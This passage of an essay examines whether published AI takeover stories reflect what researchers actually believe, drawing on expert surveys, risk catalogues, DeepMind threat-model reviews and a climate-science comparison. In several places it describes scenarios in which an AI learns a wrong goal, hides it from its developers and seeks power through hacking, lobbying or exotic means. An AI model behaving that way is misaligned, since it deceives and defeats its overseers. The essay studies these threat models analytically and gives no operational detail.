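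A much larger survey followed five years later. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then revise their answers. They rated 24 kinds of risk, using the same categories as *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of published classifications of AI risk. What experts fear can therefore be compared with what the literature covers. The catalogue figures below are from its April 2025 version, which had 1,612 entries from 65 documents. The experts' probabilities assume that nobody takes new precautions.

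| Risk | Share of entries (Slattery and colleagues) | Share of documents (Slattery and colleagues) | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 (Saeri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 4% | 25% | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 5% | 57% | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 4% | 41% | 18.0% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 7% | 48% | about 17% |
| Competition between developers or states | 1% | 21% | 16.6% |
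| False information | 3% | 37% | 12.8% |

The literature doesn't seem to neglect AI that pursues its own goals, the category closest to takeover, but it does seem to neglect competition. Competition tied for the highest average severity in the survey but accounts for only 1% of the entries, while exposure to toxic content, which wasn't among the five most severe risks, accounts for 8%. The gap may come from how harms are listed rather than from embarrassment. Competition mostly does harm by causing other problems, such as the hasty release of unsafe systems, and a list of harms can easily leave out their causes.

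### What the counts can't show

The catalogue by Slattery and colleagues is a poor measure of what people believe. An author who divides toxic content into ten types adds ten entries instead of one. Counting documents is more consistent, but it gives a document read by ten people the same weight as one read by ten million. The average document mentioned only 8 of the 24 categories, and none mentioned all of them. The catalogue also draws on classifications of risk, which excludes a story such as AI 2027, though it has probably shaped public opinion more than any classification.

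More importantly for takeover stories, the 24 categories don't distinguish the means an AI uses. An AI that wins with nanomachines and one that wins by lobbying could both fall under "AI pursuing its own goals". The catalogue's percentages might therefore stay the same even if every exotic mechanism disappeared from the literature.

The survey has the same limitation, and it defines catastrophe much more broadly than takeover, to include any event that causes more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so some risks were rated by as few as 34 people. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the thresholds may be easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change, which could distort the ratings. If experts' estimates depend on what they can picture, published stories partly shape the estimates that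 researchers use to check those stories.

In 2022 Google DeepMind's safety team summarised and criticised the main accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe, in *Threat Model Literature Review*. One of these accounts, by Rohin Shah, had no link because the review was its first public write-up. This is one case of a researcher holding a threat model before outsiders could read it.

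In a companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, the team arranged the accounts in a table by technical cause, such as faulty feedback during training, and by path to disaster. The path was either an AI that seeks power or many interacting systems that people can't easily stop. Five accounts fell in the same cell, while two cells contained only question marks. The team suggested that these two were gaps in the literature, but it had reviewed only the most popular writings, so less popular ones may contain some of the missing accounts.

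The DeepMind table has no category for weapons either. The team later published its own most likely threat model, in which a system learns the wrong goal, hides this from its developers and seeks power while society responds too weakly to the warnings. The model doesn't describe any mechanism, exotic or mundane, by which the AI would win. The team explained that too much detail might distract from the essential points and had a "higher chance of being wrong". This is a sensible choice for researchers who want to prevent the wrong goal from arising, but it means that outsiders who want to know how the AI would win have to rely on storytellers.

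The surveys and catalogues show that the record differs from what researchers believe and has changed over time, but not whether writers hold back nanotechnology more often than hacking. The evidence for that is still what individual authors have admitted about their own stories.

### When one vivid story stands for the field

An exotic story may be rare in the literature and still be the only one most people have heard of. To continue the invented example, suppose journalists mention each of the 100 exotic stories twelve times and each of the 400 others once. The exotic stories would get 1,200 of the 1,600 mentions, or 75%. Someone who read every story would conclude that researchers assign a 20% probability to exotic routes, and someone who read only the news would conclude 75%. Both would be wrong, and their errors wouldn't cancel out because they affect different people.

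Exotic mechanisms also lead to bad arguments. A critic who knows the field from the news argues against the nanomachine scenario, as Torres did with "diamondoid bacteria". Researchers who have read the more mundane scenarios conclude that the critic hasn't read the literature, while the critic thinks they are changing the subject. Better-informed critics, such as those on 80,000 Hours' list, mostly avoid this problem.

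Sudden takeover has long been the standard picture. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argued that discussion typically focused on "abrupt, dire events" and often neglected smaller disruptions that add up until society can't recover. Two years later, Jedlička still described gradual scenarios as a new class, in contrast to a conventional literature running from Yudkowsky in 2008 to Karnofsky in 2023. But a sudden takeover need not be exotic, since the AIs Karnofsky describes may strike suddenly but use mostly mundane means.

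Even people who work on AI may know little about AI safety beyond its best-known claims. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. A third had never heard of the alignment problem (how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend) or knew only its name. For *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power is useful for nearly any goal, the figure was 63%. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such ideas.

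Field concludes that good communication should start with the concepts. That may be right, but the survey can't show that ignorance causes the lack of worry, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and Field didn't ask which takeover stories they knew. Still, an expert who hasn't heard the general argument for why an AI would seek power has little besides takeover stories to judge AI safety by.

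### Details that writers withhold for safety

Some writers withhold ideas because the ideas might be correct and could help someone do harm. Nielsen gives an example from nuclear weapons. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee about a design "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". McPhee published the remark, and it prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is hard to get.

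The same caution applies to engineered pathogens, and it could reduce the number of published stories about them for reasons unrelated to belief. Suppose researchers consider a pathogen and a set of hacked factories equally likely, and have 100 stories about each. They would publish 80 of each if credibility were the only concern, but they withhold three quarters of the pathogen stories for safety. The record then contains 20 stories about pathogens and 80 about factories. The publication rate for pathogen stories is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, the same as for exotic stories in the first example. Even a reader who knew this rate couldn't tell whether the writers withheld stories out of embarrassment or for safety.

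Authors more often keep the pathogen and leave out the method. This doesn't change the number of pathogen stories, but it makes them vaguer than the rest. A reader can follow every step of a cryptocurrency theft and then learn only that the AI "releases a virus". A specialist may reasonably suspect that the author has no idea how the virus would work. People believed Taylor because he had designed real bombs, but when a novelist or blogger declines to describe a virus, readers can't tell whether the writer is being discreet or doesn't know.

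No one has measured how much writers of takeover stories leave out for fear of misuse. That fear probably matters less for nanotechnology, because a writer can't give away instructions that nobody has. Fear of ridicule may therefore keep nanomachines out of the stories, while fear of misuse keeps out the details of diseases. That would leave robots, hacking and lobbying over-represented, although a careful writer wouldn't publish working instructions for a cyberattack either.

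### The climate comparison

Climate scientists have faced a similar temptation to tone things down, and their predictions are old enough to check. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They looked at studies that compared past projections with later events, and found that scientists had more often predicted too little change than too much, although sceptics had accused them of alarmism for two decades.

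Many of the underestimates in *Climate change prediction* come from physical science reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Brysse and colleagues examined cases including Arctic ozone loss and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They suggest that the underestimates are partly caused by scientific norms. Scientists value restraint, so a dramatic result can seem less scientific than a dull one, and its author may demand more evidence before publishing it.

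The French-language outlet Pieuvre describes two of the checks on past predictions. In 2008 the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr found that sea levels had risen more than predicted in two of the three previous IPCC reports. This is weak evidence on its own, because if overestimates and underestimates were equally common, at least two of any three reports would be too low half the time. A 2009 synthesis of hundreds of studies found several subjects on which scientists had underestimated what would happen and none on which they had overestimated it. That is stronger evidence, though the subjects weren't independent, since one mistake about melting ice can make several predictions wrong.

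The comparison makes it plausible that experts who fear being called alarmist will understate a danger. It can't show that writers on AI takeover have done so, because no takeover has happened to compare with their stories. Nielsen points out that early climate science was in a similar position. At the start of the twentieth century, Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions about human-caused warming because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models came only in the 1950s and 1960s, and until then nobody could have known which of the two was understating the danger.

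The bias that Brysse and colleagues describe also differs from the filter in that it can lower the estimates themselves. In the invented example, researchers keep their beliefs and only choose what to print. If AI researchers persuade themselves of less dramatic beliefs, a private survey will not reveal the problem.

The social pressures also differ. An IPCC report has to satisfy many scientists and governments, while a takeover story may need to satisfy only its author, and some authors gain attention and sales from drama. Nielsen, who takes the danger seriously, complains that much writing about it has been "bombastic, overly speculative, or alarmist without being constructive". Some writers in a field may exaggerate while others hold back, and we can't tell from the climate evidence which group is larger.

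### What a skewed record does to defence planning

A government that divided its defence budget according to the record in the first example would spend 20% on exotic routes, although researchers put 50% on them. The real damage would probably be smaller than that gap, because planners should spend money where it does the most good, and nobody knows how to build a defence against diamondoid bacteria. Exotic plots also tend to begin with mundane steps. Yudkowsky's AI has to escape notice, order materials from a laboratory and find a human helper, so secure computers and careful suppliers would hinder both it and a more ordinary AI.

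The skew does more harm when a defence is specific to one threat and takes years to build, such as a system for detecting an unfamiliar organism. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that advanced AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Its list of dangers includes nanotechnology, bioweapons, drone swarms and weapons nobody has yet imagined. Human decisions would not speed up to match. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Planners who prepared only for the weapons in respectable stories would have little time to learn about others.

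Most of its proposals don't depend on knowing which weapon an AI would use. These include designing new institutions early, spreading data centres and chip production among democratic countries, and building AI tools that help people make decisions. This approach is reasonable because we don't know how the threat models in the public record were selected. But general preparations can't entirely replace specific ones, such as vaccines.

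Planners can also neglect threats that writers have published. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which now also covers laws and other governance documents, finds that these documents address security, privacy and transparency better than the concentration of power or the economic devaluation of human work. The last two are close to what Kulveit and colleagues warn about in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The project suggests that the pattern may depend on which risks fit existing legal concepts. A takeover story can therefore be mundane and still describe a threat that no ministry is responsible for preventing. Peter Slattery, who leads the project, told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, of a fear that decision-makers will rely on incomplete overviews and develop "collective blind spots".

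The opposite distortion also does harm. Nielsen thinks that the fame of the rogue AI story has drawn talented people into making AI obey its developers, when the deeper danger is the power that AI gives to anyone who has it. Nielsen's example is training with human feedback, which made chatbots polite enough to sell and so helped start a race between companies. Meanwhile, fewer people worked on defending society against dangerous technologies. The criticism goes too far if misaligned AI is a serious possibility, because then somebody has to work on obedience. But Nielsen is right that a single dominant story can affect what people work on as well as what they believe.

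### Is a cautious story more honest?

Writers who tone down their stories have a good defence. An author who believes that an AI could take over with or without nanotechnology can sincerely tell a story in which it doesn't use nanotechnology. Readers have to accept less to believe such a story, and anyone who finds it convincing has a reason to worry that doesn't depend on the author's more speculative opinions.

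Choosing the mechanism that is easiest to defend works as long as the author claims only that the AI *could* win that way. But people usually assume that a speaker is giving them the most relevant information available. A father of four who tells a census taker "I have two children" has said something true but misleading. A reader who asks what researchers expect is misled in much the same way if the answer is a story about what they consider easiest to defend.

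A cautious story assumes less about technology, but it therefore has to claim more about how vulnerable people and their institutions are. "An AI with self-copying nanomachines could defeat humanity" is easy to accept for anyone who grants the nanomachines. "An AI could defeat humanity with hacking, money and hired help" is a bolder claim about banks, police forces and armies. A sceptic can consistently accept the first claim and reject the second.

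Readers' trust depends on how they learn about the omission. If the authors explain it beside the story, readers can take it into account. If readers discover it later, perhaps in a co-author's comment, they may wonder what else was adjusted for their benefit. A frightened reader may then conclude that the truth is worse than the published version, while a sceptic may conclude that the authors' real beliefs are too silly to print.

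### How writers could correct the record

The simplest remedy is to label a lower bound as one and say how far it is from the author's best guess. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, as summarised in *Threat Model Literature Review*, is a good model. Carlsmith broke the argument into six claims, estimated the probability of each given the ones before it, and multiplied them to get a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Because a catastrophe could also happen in a way that didn't fit all six claims, Carlsmith treated 5% as a lower bound and would have added a couple of percentage points for those other scenarios.

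Someone writing a takeover story could add a similar one-sentence note, saying, for example, that the plot needs no nanotechnology, that they give routes like it 30% of the total probability of takeover, and that they give most of the rest to stranger routes. The note won't reach everyone, because people repeat numbers and plots without their notes, but a critic or planner who looked for it would find it.

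Authors can go further and publish their best guess in full. *Clarifying AI X-risk* does this for the causes of misalignment, and marks where DeepMind's team agreed and where it disagreed. It also separates which threat model the team thought most likely from how likely the team thought a catastrophe was, so readers can learn the first without learning whether the team was optimistic. The drawback for takeover stories is that journalists may quote only the best guess, in which case the author gains nothing by writing a more believable plot.

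A set of scenarios is harder to reduce to one picture. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses the same seven characteristics to describe sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control and four other dangers, including cyberattacks and geopolitical conflict. AI Impacts keeps a list of arguments for AI risk, each with counterarguments and the names of people who probably endorse it. One entry names Christiano, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A newcomer can see from this that people who tell very different stories share much of their reasoning. But AI Impacts has to infer who believes what from published statements, so any distortion the filter caused in those statements carries over to its list.

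No set of scenarios can be complete. A reader of the 2021 survey was trying to build scenarios systematically by listing features, such as the speed of AI progress, and giving each one three or four possible values. Without some ranking, the method produced tens of millions of combinations. A dozen features with four values each would give 4¹², or about 17 million. Someone has to choose a few to write up, and could easily choose the respectable ones. An editor could reduce this bias by choosing scenarios according to researchers' private estimates, including at least one that its author finds embarrassing.

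Those estimates don't exist yet for mechanisms, but they would be fairly easy to collect. An anonymous survey could ask researchers to assume that AI has taken over and to divide 100% among nanotechnology, pathogens, hacking, persuasion, ordinary weapons, economic dependence and anything else. It could then ask which of these routes they had described in public, which they had left out, and whether the reason was ridicule, safety, lack of time or lack of belief. The answers would give readers a rough estimate of the missing ratio and distinguish writers who feared ridicule from those who left a route out for safety.
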